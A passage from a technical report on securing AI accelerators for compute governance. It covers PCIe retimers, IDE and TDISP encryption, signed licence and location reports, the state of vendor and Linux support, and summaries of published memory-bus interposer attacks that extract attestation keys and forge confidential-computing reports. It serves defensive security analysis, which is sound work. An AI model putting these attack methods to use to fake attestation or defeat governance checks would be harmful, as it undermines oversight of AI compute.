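IDE doesn't restrict what the owner sends either. A hostile host can send the GPU any command with a valid authentication code. Any rule the accelerator enforces therefore has to work even if every packet comes from an attacker, and a rule that does doesn't depend on the retimer. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design of this kind, with thousands of independent security blocks spread through the accelerator. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to get around every block without damaging it.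 If the blocks received signed licences over PCIe, a retimer could withhold a licence, but that would only shut down the owner's own chip.

The link matters again if the component that checks the rules is elsewhere in the server. Petrie and Aarne propose a *guarantee processor*, a small, auditable chip that monitors an accelerator and certifies that its work follows agreed rules. One quick way to add it to existing servers is to plug it into a spare PCIe slot and let it read the accelerator's memory. They warn that a sophisticated owner may be able to fake these reads when they pass through several components, and they leave open how to make the reads more reliable.

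A purpose-built retimer could be one of those components. It could return harmless-looking data while the accelerator worked on something else, although consistently faking a large training run would be much harder than changing a few packets. IDE could prevent this if its two ends were the accelerator and the guarantee processor, and if those chips authenticated each other and set up the keys without the host's TSM. Petrie and Aarne note that, as of early 2025, NVIDIA's confidential computing blocked memory reads from third-party devices, so the scheme would need NVIDIA's help.

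Authenticated encryption can also help limit which accelerators work together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews a proposal called Fixed Set, in which a chip could exchange data at high speed only with a chosen group of other chips. If the chips identified each other only once, at startup, an owner with an interposer could let two approved chips complete this check and then connect one of them to an unapproved chip. If the chips also encrypted and authenticated all later traffic, the unapproved chip would lack the key it needed to communicate.

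Petrie and Aarne describe a protocol for this that uses the same AES-GCM method as IDE. They estimate that encrypting all of an H100's PCIe traffic would take about 0.5% of the chip's computing power, and that encrypting its faster NVLink traffic, which IDE doesn't cover, would take about 3%. Their protocol gives each sender one key for all its recipients, so an owner who broke into a single chip could read or forge traffic from every chip that sends to it.

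### A signed report to an outside verifier

An accelerator can also sign a report about itself and send it to the regulator over the internet. The retimer is then one of many untrusted carriers, along with the host, the owner's network and every router on the way. None of them can change the report without invalidating the signature, or replace it with an old report if the regulator's request includes a fresh random number. They can only delay or block it.

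A regulator therefore has to decide in advance what a missing report means. Petrie and Aarne suggest that accelerators regularly send an "all OK" signal and that someone investigates any that stop sending it. A stricter approach requires the chip to receive a new licence periodically. Ansari describes one such scheme, in which a GPU drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. Under these rules, blocking messages no longer benefits the owner.

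Delay matters mainly when the report is about location. Ansari describes a method in which trusted servers in known places send a challenge to the chip and time the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A retimer that adds 64 nanoseconds in each direction makes the chip seem about 19 metres farther away, which is negligible. An owner can add a longer delay anywhere on the route, but this only makes the chip seem farther away, so it can't support a false claim that the chip is nearby.

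This reasoning depends on the signing key staying inside the chip. An owner who extracted the key could put a copy next to the trusted server and keep the chip on another continent. The signature also covers only what the chip measured. A count of the chip's own operations doesn't depend on the link, but a signature over data the chip received doesn't show whether the owner changed that data before it arrived.

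### Three attacks on the memory bus

All three arrangements assume that at least one end stays trustworthy even when the owner has physical access to it. In three 2025 studies, researchers tested this assumption for the processor by placing interposers between server processors and their memory modules, which are much easier to reach than the inside of a chip. The memory's contents were encrypted in each case.

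| Study | Memory type | Reported cost | What the researchers achieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Read protected memory on Intel servers and defeated attestation on AMD servers |
| WireTap | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Extracted an Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an Intel attestation key from a fully updated server, and other signing keys from an AMD one |

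Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an interposer to access memory that the processor should have kept out of reach. On Intel servers, it worked against SGX, an older technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. On AMD servers, it worked against SEV-SNP, which protects virtual machines, and SecurityWeek reported that it also defeated SEV-SNP's attestation on fully patched systems. KU Leuven's researchers suggest data-center maintenance staff or a government as likely attackers, since the attack requires access to the motherboard, which the machine's owner already has.

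WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, only observed the memory traffic. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the two DDR4 attacks at $50 to $1,000. WireTap's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that an attacker with the key they extracted can pose as genuine SGX hardware while running the code without SGX's protection.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) matters most for AI servers. It extended the attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers, using second-hand equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. The extracted key let the researchers sign false attestation reports for TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. They also passed off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, which let them run GPU workloads without protection while appearing to have it.

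Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and an observer can recognise repeats. IDE avoids this weakness with its packet counter. None of the three studies reports breaking IDE, but an owner who can forge the processor's attestation doesn't need to, because they can falsely attest that the link was encrypted and the right software was running.

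That undermines the arrangement in which both ends are attested. Most designs for protected GPU computing rely on a trusted environment on the processor to protect the GPU's driver, according to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*. The attack also affects the newest hardware. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists Xeon 6, the family that has IDE and TDX Connect, among the affected platforms.

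The other two arrangements hold up better. The three studies attacked the processor's memory, and none extracted a GPU's key. The borrowed NVIDIA report accurately described a real GPU, but the attacker misrepresented which computer that GPU was in. This invalidates a claim that a particular job ran on a protected GPU. It does much less harm to a chip's signed report of its own location or operation count, because the report is still true of that chip. The lack of a published attack on a GPU's key is weak reassurance, though, because Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA doesn't claim its confidential computing is secure against sophisticated physical tampering.

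### The manufacturers' replies

Intel said that TEE.fail didn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for planning no fixes for Battering RAM, in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), or for TEE.fail, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

Scope is probably only part of the explanation. In December 2025, AMD released firmware updates for a different attack that also needs physical access, even though AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* places that attack outside the threat model too. The difference may be that firmware could fix that one. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, and they expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

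The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a tenant who trusts a large cloud company to guard its buildings. Chuang and colleagues suggest that such users check that a server is in a secure cloud site, or accept only specific processors known to be in one. *TEE Anchor* (2026) develops a similar idea, in which an organisation vouches for its own guarded machines. These remedies all require the user to trust the operator, but the operator is the party the regulator suspects. They could still work if the regulator's inspectors guarded the site or sealed the machines.

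An owner may not need an interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which are several years old. The attack extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation key.

Some newer governance research does not cover these attacks. *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for proving properties of large AI models with TDX and an H100, excludes memory-bus interposers and swapped GPUs, two of the most likely attacks when a regulator faces a determined owner.

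### Draft guidance for a similar bus

The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, takes physical attackers more seriously on another connection inside the server, the bus to the *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM). Many servers have this security chip, which stores measurements of the software the processor loads at startup and signs them for a verifier. In older designs the bus is unprotected, so an interposer can replace the true measurements with false ones. The group's draft *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), released for public comment in May, describes how to prevent this.

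The draft says that on some servers, programmable logic chips already sit between the processor and the TPM, and that an attacker who takes one over remotely may be able to act as an interposer without touching the server. This description could almost apply to retimers. The draft also says that, because supply chains are complex, it is reasonable to assume a motivated attacker will have physical access at some point.

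The main solution is an SPDM session, as in TDISP, but here the processor proves its identity too:

1. A root of trust inside the processor's package measures the early startup firmware and derives a key from the result.
2. The firmware adds the TPM's identity to the certificate for that key.
3. The firmware uses the key to open an encrypted session with the TPM and sends later measurements through it.
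4. A remote verifier checks which firmware ran, which TPM received the measurements, and whether the two chips belong together.

The last check addresses an attack in which an interposer sends the true measurements to a fake TPM and false ones to the real TPM, a trick much like the borrowed NVIDIA report. A similar record of which GPU belongs with which processor could expose a GPU report from another computer, as long as the processor's own key was safe. The draft doesn't cover denial of service or attacks that steal the chips' root secrets or open their packages. Its preferred option is to keep the measurements off the bus and inside the processor's package, where an interposer can't reach them.

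### What governance proposals say about links

Some proposals for governing AI hardware also put the checks inside the accelerator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) combines a guarantee processor with a tamper-proof enclosure. Petrie and Aarne also consider an *interlock*, a component inside the enclosure that all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through. It encrypts what leaves, so a retimer outside the enclosure carries only ciphertext.

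The enclosure could surround one chip, a tray of accelerators or a whole rack. A larger one is quicker to deploy, and links inside it need less encryption because the owner can't easily reach them, but it has to stay closed even when something inside fails. Petrie and Aarne think state-backed attackers could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof if inspectors can detect tampering afterwards, as they do with seals on nuclear material. This standard is more realistic because an owner cheating on a large scale would have to open thousands of machines without leaving a trace.

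Ansari sees a substantial but narrowing gap between the attestation that cloud customers use and attestation that would withstand a state with physical access. The memory-bus studies suggest that the gap is still wide on the processor side.

Petrie and Aarne warn about faked PCIe reads but don't specify which components could fake them, and no published governance proposal appears to deal with retimers or their firmware. This gap matters for large enclosures, because a seal around a tray would stop the owner from replacing a retimer but not from sending it new firmware through the BMC. Unless the retimer's secure boot rejects the owner's firmware, inspectors who relied on an unencrypted link inside the enclosure would have to confirm that firmware on that particular chip can't rewrite packets.

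## Where IDE and TDISP are in use

Encryption can replace trust in a retimer only on links that use it. The processor, the device and sometimes a switch must contain the necessary circuits, and firmware, a hypervisor, a guest operating system and a driver must turn them on. A server can have all the circuits and still send unprotected packets. It therefore helps to separate four stages of adoption: a specification exists, chips contain the circuits, released software uses them, and customers can buy or rent the result.

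As of December 2026, Intel and AMD have server processors with circuits for IDE and TDISP, and Linux can turn on IDE on AMD systems. The code that lets a confidential virtual machine accept a device was still under review in spring 2026. NVIDIA sells GPUs with confidential computing, but every confidential computing mode in its August 2025 release notes encrypts data in software and sends it over an ordinary PCIe link.

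### Linux 6.19 and later kernels

Linux runs most AI servers, and its public development shows which parts of IDE and TDISP support are finished. Version 6.19, released on 8 February 2026, was the first with PCIe link encryption, according to KernelNewbies' *Linux 6.19* (2026). Williams explains in *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'* that the contribution consisted of shared infrastructure and the code for AMD's processors. Developers from AMD, Intel and Arm had agreed on the shared infrastructure, but Intel's and Arm's own implementations were not included.

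The framework adds a few control files to each capable device. An administrator uses `connect` to have the TSM open a secure session with the device and set up IDE. Another file, `bound`, shows whether an interface has entered TDISP's locked state. The framework's change history (Linux kernel, *kernel/linux.git/drivers/pci/tsm.c, branch v7.2-rc5*, 2025) also describes a channel that lets a virtual machine send requests to the TSM. The host kernel carries these messages without interpreting them but blocks any request outside a defined set of purposes.

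These functions don't yet form a working system for confidential virtual machines. Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, divides the work into four phases. The table shows the latest confirmed state of each phase.

| Phase | AMD | Intel | Arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The host sets up IDE | In Linux 6.19 | Patches, March 2026 | Patches for comment, April 2026 |
| 2. A virtual machine locks and accepts a device | Patches, February 2026 | Left for later | Patches for comment, April 2026 |
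| 3. The device can use private memory, and the virtual machine can use protected registers | Planned | Left for later | Partly in the April patches |
| 4. The virtual machine checks certificates and measurements | Planned | Left for later | Partly in the April patches |

After phase 1, the link is encrypted, but a confidential virtual machine has no way to give a device access to its private memory. The host's software can therefore still read whatever the two exchange unless they encrypt it themselves. KernelNewbies's statement that the host's operating system can't snoop on the encrypted traffic between them describes the finished system.

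Phase 1 of the Linux plan matters most against a retimer, because a retimer is on the link. An operator could use IDE even on a server that runs no confidential virtual machines, to keep data from the chips along the path. But AMD's firmware doesn't validate the device's certificate chain, and the Linux plan leaves certificates to phase 4. Until then, the operator has to check the certificate some other way, or a purpose-built retimer could impersonate the device.

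Intel's code is further behind. In March, Xu (2026), in *[PATCH v2 00/31] PCI/TSM*, posted 31 patches for TDX Connect. They cover only link encryption and aimed for Linux 7.1, which Xu called "quite aggressive". One preparatory patch, Gao (2026), *Introduce a "tdx_host" device*, entered the TDX development branch in May. It creates a virtual device to represent Intel's TSM, which, unlike AMD's, isn't a device that Linux can see. The patch as posted, *[PATCH v10 06/25] coco/tdx-host*, lists TDX Connect among the reasons for adding the device.

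The changes to TDX for Linux 7.2 also let an administrator update the TDX module without restarting the server, according to *[GIT PULL] x86/tdx for 7.2-rc1*. This should make it easier to install a module that changes IDE keys at every handover, a defence against one of the faults PCI-SIG disclosed in 2025.

For Arm, Kumar (2026), in *[RFC PATCH v4 01/14] coco* proposes the host's side of IDE, and Kumar (2026), in *[RFC PATCH v4 00/11] coco/TSM* proposes the virtual machine's side. In the second series, the virtual machine checks the host's copies of the device's evidence against digests from the TSM, and lets the device use its memory only after attestation succeeds. Both series were still requests for comments in April, and both build on basic support for Arm's confidential virtual machines, which was also unfinished. Price's series *Support for Arm CCA in KVM*, in its twelfth version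 with 46 patches, was still under discussion in February.

By the fifth test version of Linux 7.2, the framework's main file hadn't changed since November 2025. The later phases would probably have to change that file, so they probably hadn't been merged by then, although some of the work could be in other files. The stable version on 10 November 2026 was 7.3.4 (OpenNET, *Latest Linux kernel releases*, 2026), and Torvalds had released a test version of 7.4 two days earlier (*Linux 7.4-rc2*, 2026). Whether the Intel or Arm series was merged into 7.3 or 7.4 is unconfirmed.

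The version number also doesn't reliably show what a particular server can do, because cloud operators and Linux distributors often add code that the main version lacks. The control files are a better guide. If there is no TSM entry under `/sys/class/tsm`, the framework has no security manager to work with, and the kernel can't set up IDE through it.

### Intel, AMD and Arm processors

Intel announced hardware support for TDX Connect on "many" Xeon 6 processors in 2025. In *Announcing Intel® TDX Connect Support on Intel® Xeon® 6*, AnandP wrote that to use it, customers would also need devices and a host operating system that supported it, and that these would probably not be fully ready until later that year. This was optimistic, at least for the main version of Linux, since the second draft of the first phase of patches appeared in March 2026.

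Intel still seems committed to trusted I/O. In October 2026 it announced that the processors code-named Diamond Rapids will be the last to support SGX, its older technology for protecting single programs, though it will support existing SGX systems into the early 2030s. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will concentrate on TDX instead and lists trusted I/O among the planned additions.

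AMD listed its EPYC 9005 processors as possibly affected by the 2025 faults, so they have IDE in silicon. With Linux 6.19, AMD became the first of the three to have code released in the main version of Linux.

Arm differs because it designs an architecture that other companies build into chips. Kumar's patches follow a beta version of the specification for Arm's TSM. A server chip may support the specification before it is final, but customers would then depend on a software interface that could still change.

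### How NVIDIA's bounce buffers work

NVIDIA didn't wait for any of this. Its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, work with confidential virtual machines on processors that have no IDE at all. The method is a bounce buffer, an area of memory that the virtual machine deliberately leaves open to the rest of the system. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how it works:

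1. The driver in the virtual machine opens an SPDM session with the GPU's firmware, and the two derive a shared key.
2. The virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation report. GPU programs can run only after this succeeds.
3. To send a prompt to the GPU, the driver encrypts it with AES-GCM, using a 256-bit key, and puts the result in the bounce buffer.
4. The GPU's copy engine reads the buffer over PCIe, checks the authentication code, decrypts the prompt and stores it in the GPU's protected memory.

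An answer takes the same route in reverse. The virtual machine's own memory stays closed to the GPU throughout.

The virtual machine's driver is one end of this SPDM session and holds the keys, whereas in TDISP the processor's TSM does so and programs the keys into the root port. The bounce buffer therefore needs no special hardware in the root port, and any switches and retimers on the path carry ordinary packets with encrypted contents.

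Nertney and Mandakolathur say that any request or response that enters or leaves the GPU must be encrypted, which is too broad. This can be true of the contents, but not of the packets that carry them. To fetch a prompt from the buffer, the GPU has to send a read request containing an address, and without IDE that request crosses the link unencrypted.

### What a retimer can do to a bounce buffer

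One of NVIDIA's stated goals for confidential computing is to prevent interposers on PCIe from leaking data or code. For this goal, the bounce buffer protects against a malicious retimer about as well as IDE does. Both use AES-GCM with a counter at each end, so the retimer can't read the data, and the transfer fails if the retimer changes or replays it.

The differences are in the packets around the data:

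| | Bounce buffer | IDE with TDISP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who encrypts on the host's side | The driver, in software | The root port, in hardware |
| Data in the transfer | Encrypted and authenticated | Encrypted and authenticated |
| Packet headers | Readable and open to changes | Authenticated, with part of the address optionally encrypted |
| Invented packets | The link accepts them | The port rejects them |
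| Memory that a forged GPU write can reach | Pages the virtual machine shares | Pages outside private memory |
| Extra copying | Yes | No |

A purpose-built retimer can therefore still send requests that appear to come from the GPU, as on any unencrypted link. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the processor lets such requests reach only memory that the virtual machine has marked as shared. Forged contents in an encrypted buffer would fail authentication, but the retimer could alter any other data that the driver keeps in shared memory and trusts without checking. Lin and colleagues exploited this kind of trust when they took over a host through NVIDIA's ordinary driver, though they didn't test a confidential virtual machine.

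A retimer can't determine where in the virtual machine's private memory the data comes from or ends up, because the addresses on the link belong to the bounce buffer. The buffer may hide this better than IDE does, but a retimer can still detect the size and timing of each transfer.

NVIDIA excludes denial of service and "sophisticated physical attacks" from the scope of its confidential computing. A retimer that copies or changes packets seems to fall within NVIDIA's goal of protecting against interposers. Memory-bus attacks, which can undermine the processor's attestation, probably fall outside that goal.

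#### Keys that last as long as the virtual machine

The white paper says that NVIDIA's software replaces encryption keys automatically, but NVIDIA (2025) lists exceptions in its August release notes. Key replacement didn't work in the single-GPU mode for Blackwell or in the mode that combines eight Hopper GPUs. For the eight-GPU mode, the notes warn that an attacker with physical access could record the encrypted traffic and try to break the key. To get new keys, a customer has to shut down the virtual machine and start it again.

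A retimer is well placed to make such a recording, but the practical risk is small. AES-GCM weakens so slowly that even a year of heavy traffic under one key would help an attacker very little.

The notes also warn that the initialization values can run out, which crashes the application. At a billion transfers a second, a counter using all 96 bits of the value would last more than two trillion years, so the counter that runs out must be a much smaller part of the value. The failure is at least safe, since the GPU stops instead of reusing a value.

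### Protected PCIe mode and unencrypted NVLink

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink. On Hopper, NVIDIA supports confidential computing across these GPUs through Protected PCIe mode, which gives one confidential virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server and the four NVSwitch chips that connect them. The driver still encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs and passes it through bounce buffers, but traffic between the GPUs crosses NVLink unencrypted.

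Protected PCIe mode leaves out NVLink encryption to improve performance, according to NVIDIA's announcement of general availability. A reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, calls this an explicit trade-off to meet customer demand and confirms that a physical attack could compromise the data. It gives three reasons why such an attack would be difficult. NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to get a protocol analyzer for it. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to attach one, and the attachment might disturb the signal enough for the customer to notice slower performance or corrupted data.

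These are good reasons to expect few attacks from a technician with ordinary equipment. They apply less to a government or a server's owner, who could afford to develop an analyzer and practise on their own machines. Details of a secret protocol also tend to get out as more people work with it.

The PCIe retimers still have no access to the data, because NVLink traffic doesn't pass through them. According to the release notes, GPUs in Protected PCIe mode can exchange data directly only over NVLink. The NVSwitches do handle the unencrypted data, and attestation covers their configuration as well as that of the GPUs.

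Blackwell closes the gap with encryption circuits in NVLink. They run at close to the link's full speed, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum. Software support came later than the hardware. One user found that NVLink didn't appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs, but later reported that eight B200 GPUs worked with full NVLink encryption under driver version 590.

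### Blackwell's link to the processor

NVLink encryption covers traffic between GPUs. For the PCIe link to the processor, AnandP wrote in 2025 that NVIDIA planned to support IDE and TDISP on Blackwell. In their white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur present IDE and TDISP as an alternative to bounce buffers for one to eight GPUs, which requires a compatible processor and "supported firmware and driver releases". But they also write that systems with B100 and B200 GPUs can use this kind of encryption "in the future".

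The release notes from the same month are clearer. They cover version 580 of the driver and name each single-GPU mode after its method:

| GPU | Mode in the August 2025 release |
| --- | --- |
| Hopper | One GPU, with a bounce buffer |
| Blackwell B200 | One GPU, with a bounce buffer |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | One GPU, with a bounce buffer |
| Hopper, eight GPUs | Protected PCIe, with a bounce buffer |

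NVIDIA described the B200's confidential computing mode as generally available, so a customer could buy a Blackwell GPU with full support for that mode and get no IDE on the PCIe link.

A more recent NVIDIA benchmark, *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026), tests B300 GPUs with driver version 595. It doesn't name the transfer method, but the software it lists makes bounce buffers much more likely. The host ran Linux 6.17 and the virtual machine ran Linux 6.8, while mainline Linux didn't support IDE until 6.19. Ubuntu could have added the missing code to both kernels, but they seem to be its standard ones. NVIDIA also says that encryption reduces bandwidth between the processor and the GPU and can force copies to wait for each other, which is consistent with encryption in software.

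It is therefore not confirmed, as of late 2026, that any released NVIDIA software uses IDE for the GPU's PCIe link. NVIDIA may have added it in a later driver. A buyer can check NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, which lists the supported combinations of GPU, firmware, driver and confidential computing mode. The mode's name should include "TDISP" or "IDE", because "confidential computing" also covers the method that doesn't use IDE.

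In the newer GB200 and Vera Rubin racks, the processor and GPUs communicate over NVLink-C2C instead of PCIe, so PCIe encryption matters there mainly for network cards and drives. NVIDIA's small DGX Spark computer, which uses the Blackwell-based GB10 chip, does not support confidential computing in any form, according to the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*.

### What encryption costs in practice

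NVIDIA benchmarked the language model Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion parameters, on an HGX B300 server with an Intel processor and TDX, both with and without confidential computing. The table shows how much confidential computing reduced the number of tokens per second for each GPU.

| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 tokens in, 1,024 out | 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
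| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The average performance loss is 4.9% with short prompts and 2.8% with long ones. NVIDIA's figure of up to 98% of normal performance is close to the best case, and only two of the 14 results reach it. But a loss of a few percent is small enough for most customers to accept.

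NVIDIA attributes the loss mainly to the extra delay each time the processor gives the GPU a piece of work. The delay is roughly fixed, so it matters less with long prompts, which make each piece of work larger. Developers reduced the effect by changing SGLang, the program that served the model, and FlashInfer, a library of GPU routines. For example, SGLang now reads back finished tokens in a separate worker, so the rest of the program doesn't wait for the encrypted copy. Customers with older software would probably lose more.

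Two details may make the result look better than it is. The baseline ran without an SGLang option for symmetric memory, which can speed up communication between GPUs, so a customer who normally uses that option could see a larger gap. NVIDIA also lists time to first token, the delay a user notices after sending a prompt, among its measurements but leaves it out of the published table.

No published benchmark appears to compare bounce buffers with IDE on the same hardware. NVIDIA expects IDE to be faster because it removes the need to copy data in and out of a shared buffer. If the B300 test used bounce buffers, IDE could have recovered at most 7.5% of the throughput in any of these settings, and in practice less, because IDE itself uses some bandwidth.

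The gain should be larger for work that moves more data across the link. A GPU's 17.5 GB share of a model with 70 billion parameters takes at least 0.32 seconds to load over a sixteen-lane PCIe 5.0 link with IDE. With a bounce buffer, it would take at least 1.75 seconds if the driver could encrypt 10 GB a second. The difference matters for a service that often swaps models, or that keeps part of a model in the server's main memory and fetches it for every token, but hardly matters for a server that loads one model and runs it for weeks.

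IDE would improve security as well as speed, because the port would reject forged packets that the driver has to handle when a bounce buffer is used. But bounce buffers already prevent a retimer from reading the data, so customers who run ordinary inference have no urgent reason to demand IDE. This may partly explain why it has been slow to arrive.

### Network cards, drives and switches

AnandP names smart network cards and storage drives alongside GPUs as devices for TDX Connect, and says Intel is working with their makers. A product's datasheet can show whether its chip has IDE and TDISP. Whether a confidential virtual machine can use these features depends on a driver for the device and the same Linux phases as for a GPU.

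Virtual machines have less need of IDE for network cards and drives, because they can encrypt the data themselves. Data sent to a remote server passes through many machines that the customer doesn't control, so the customer's software should encrypt it before it reaches the network card. The software can also encrypt data before writing it to a drive. In both cases, the data passing through a retimer in front of the device is already encrypted, even without IDE.

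The exception is high-speed traffic between GPUs in different servers. Normally a network card can read and write a GPU's memory directly, which NVIDIA calls GPUDirect RDMA. According to NVIDIA's release notes, this doesn't work in confidential mode, so data for another server has to pass through the virtual machine's memory first, which slows large training runs across many servers. TDISP could help by letting the virtual machine accept the network card as trusted, but the GPU, the network card and the software would all have to support direct transfers.

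Under Selective IDE, a switch only has to forward the encrypted packets, a feature that Nertney and Mandakolathur call "IDE flow through" and require for any switch between the processor and the GPU. In the HGX B300, that switch is built into NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 network chips, so IDE between the processor and a B300 depends on those chips as well as on NVIDIA's GPU and driver. The Linux framework also allows for a switch with its own security manager, which can manage security for the devices below it.

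### Hypervisors and cloud services

On Linux servers, the hypervisor is usually KVM, which is part of the kernel. Kardashevskiy's third phase includes the changes to KVM that give a device access to private memory, and Xu's patches for Intel don't change KVM. Until the KVM changes are finished, a server with KVM can encrypt the link but can't complete the TDISP process for a confidential virtual machine, unless its operator has added the missing code.

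Products based on bounce buffers are further along. NVIDIA supports KVM with both Intel and AMD processors, according to its release notes. Lenovo Press has instructions for setting up confidential computing on Lenovo servers with Hopper GPUs. NVIDIA also has a system for confidential containers, which package an application with everything it needs to run. The system's first general release supports single H100 and H200 GPUs and the H100's Protected PCIe mode, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*.

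Microsoft and Google both rent out confidential virtual machines with H100 GPUs. NVIDIA documents IDE and TDISP only for Blackwell, so these services must use bounce buffers. Microsoft has made the clearest public commitment to IDE. In Intel's 2025 announcement, Microsoft said it would bring TDX Connect to future generations of Azure's confidential virtual machines, but it said the work was in early development and gave no date.

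*NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* (Buck, 2026) reports that Amazon made Vera Rubin systems generally available on 1 December 2026 and plans to install two million more NVIDIA GPUs in 2027 and 2028. Access to a new GPU doesn't guarantee that its links are encrypted. A customer who wants IDE has to ask the provider whether it is on, between which two ports, and whether the virtual machine can accept the device through TDISP. If the virtual machine can't, the customer has to trust the provider's other answers.

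### Products and stages

The table covers only IDE and TDISP, so a bounce buffer doesn't count as support. A product marked "not confirmed" may well have reached that stage.

| Product | Specified | In silicon | Released software | Offered to customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intel Xeon 6 with TDX Connect | Yes | Yes, on many models | Linux patches for link encryption, merge not confirmed | Planned for Azure, no date |
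| AMD EPYC 9005 with SEV-TIO | Yes | Yes | Link encryption in Linux 6.19, device acceptance not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Arm processors | Beta version | Not confirmed | Linux patches for comment | Not confirmed |
| NVIDIA Hopper | No documented mode | No documented support | No, bounce buffers only | No, bounce buffers only |
| NVIDIA B200 | Yes | Yes, according to NVIDIA | Bounce buffers in August 2025, IDE not confirmed since | Not confirmed |
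| NVIDIA B300 | Yes | Not confirmed | Probably bounce buffers in NVIDIA's 2026 test | Not confirmed |
| NVIDIA GB200 and Vera Rubin, processor to GPU | Not applicable (NVLink-C2C) | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Network cards and drives | Yes | Depends on the product | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| PCIe switches that forward IDE packets | Yes | Depends on the product | Switch needs no keys for Selective IDE | Not confirmed |
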